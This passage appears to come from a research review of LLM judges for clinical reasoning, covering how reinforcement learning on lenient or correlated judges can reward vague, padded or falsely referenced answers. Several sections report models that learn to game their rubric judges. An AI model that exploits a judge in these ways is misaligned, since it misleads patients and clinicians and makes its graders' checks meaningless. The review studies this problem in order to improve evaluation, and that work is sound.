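Judges can share mistakes even when they work differently. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three low-cost LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of Jev's most confident errors on essays, chatbot replies and similar texts, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Human raters had disagreed about most of these items, which may explain some of the overlap. With another model of the same type as Jev, the overlap on HealthBench was smaller, at 44% against an expected 25%. Pooling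 the judges' verdicts never reliably beat the best single judge.

Kohli and colleagues didn't test combinations of judges on UroReason. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 63 of the 145 problematic segments and Sonnet rejected 59, so together they caught between 63 and 122, depending on how much their rejections overlap. At the low end, paying for Sonnet as well would catch no additional problems, and at the high end, the pair would catch 84% of them. Counting the overlap would require no new experiments.

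### How training could reward vagueness

Reinforcement learning strengthens the answers that score above average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the scores come from a judge that makes random mistakes. After the usual rescaling of rewards, the average advantage of a good answer over a bad one is

```
advantage = J ÷ standard deviation of the reward
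```

If J is positive, bad answers gradually disappear, and the judge's mistakes only slow this down. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, bad answers take over. When Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards for Python programming tasks, the model improved or got worse depending on the sign of J, as they had predicted.

If each UroReason segment is treated as a separate answer, the formula implies that training would start at about a third of the speed possible with a perfect judge when using Sonnet's verdicts, and about a sixth when using gpt-oss-20B's. Training on Qwen3-30B's verdicts would make no progress.

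Other experiments with code also suggest that random leniency does little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a reward that accepted half of the bad programs and rejected 5% of the good ones led to a peak test score of 0.878. With both error rates at 5%, the peak was 0.892.

But a judge's mistakes on clinical reasoning probably aren't random. Suppose it accepts three kinds of segment at these invented rates:

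| Kind of segment | Share before training | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 90% |
| Obviously wrong | 25% | 20% |
| Vague but plausible | 25% | 95% |

This judge accepts 57.5% of the problematic segments overall, so its J is about 0.33, close to Sonnet's. Training on its verdicts would first remove the obvious errors, and the model would seem to improve. The remaining bad segments would all be vague, and the judge accepts vague segments slightly more often than sound ones. Its J would then be −0.05, and further training would favour vague segments.

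The same process could favour fluent claims with no connection to the case, because vague claims are hard to disprove and a model can write them without getting any details right. This is an inference, since nobody has trained a model on the UroReason judges' verdicts.

Training on a lenient judge's verdicts may not always amplify its mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on programming tasks where the tests naturally let some faulty programs through, so the tests' mistakes weren't random. The faulty programs persisted but didn't become more common. Clinical judges may be easier to exploit, because a model can change how a claim sounds without changing its content, whereas a program has to pass the test when it runs.

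### What clinical training experiments have found

*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that a clinical judge can reward vagueness. Hua and colleagues trained a small model to diagnose pathology cases and used a larger model to check whether its diagnoses matched the correct one. The checker favoured vague diagnoses that could match many diseases. To counter this, they gave the checker a list of similar but wrong diagnoses for some cases, and the small model lost points if its diagnosis matched most of them. The checker favoured vague diagnoses even though it had the correct one, so a judge without the correct diagnosis could easily be worse.

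*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model learns to exploit its judge. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120B as the judge. Three stronger models then graded the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met all three stronger models rejected.

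With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of apparent progress that was false rose from 39% to 65%. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With gpt-oss-120B as the judge, the false share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept rising. But gpt-oss-120B missed most of the problematic UroReason segments, so it seems to be a much better judge when it has specific criteria to check.

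The judges' mistakes resemble the partly true segments in UroReason. Across the medical and science experiments, 33% of the wrongly credited criteria required two things when the answer contained only one. In another 17%, the answer included the main claim but lacked a reason, contrast or qualifier. Both judges made nearly the same mix of mistakes, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

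Training with a better judge, gpt-oss-120B, still left problems. When the three stronger models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's on 78% of the medical questions. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less factually correct and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

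*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger decline. After training on medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B's score on the detailed HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

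Much of this damage came from how the rubric added up points. In a test on 300 cases, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the researchers gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them and avoided a listed failure, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score. But the judge's leniency also grew during training. At first, on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that a different judge failed. After training, it did so on nearly half.

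In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), LLM judges that couldn't check citations scored clinical text on whether it looked well referenced, not on whether the references existed. Training on such scores could teach a model to invent convincing references, though the study didn't test this.

Training with a judge that is always right about the final answer can still produce poor reasoning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a model on simulated patients, using a program that scored its final action exactly. The model often learned to commit too early, sometimes after a single question. Rewarding the model for questions that reduced uncertainty gave better results in the diagnostic task, although the test set had only two high-risk cases.

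Language models graded the results in both rubric experiments, so the size of the decline depends partly on those graders. Neither experiment had physicians compare the reasoning before and after training, which would be the best way to test whether a lenient judge makes a clinical model vaguer.
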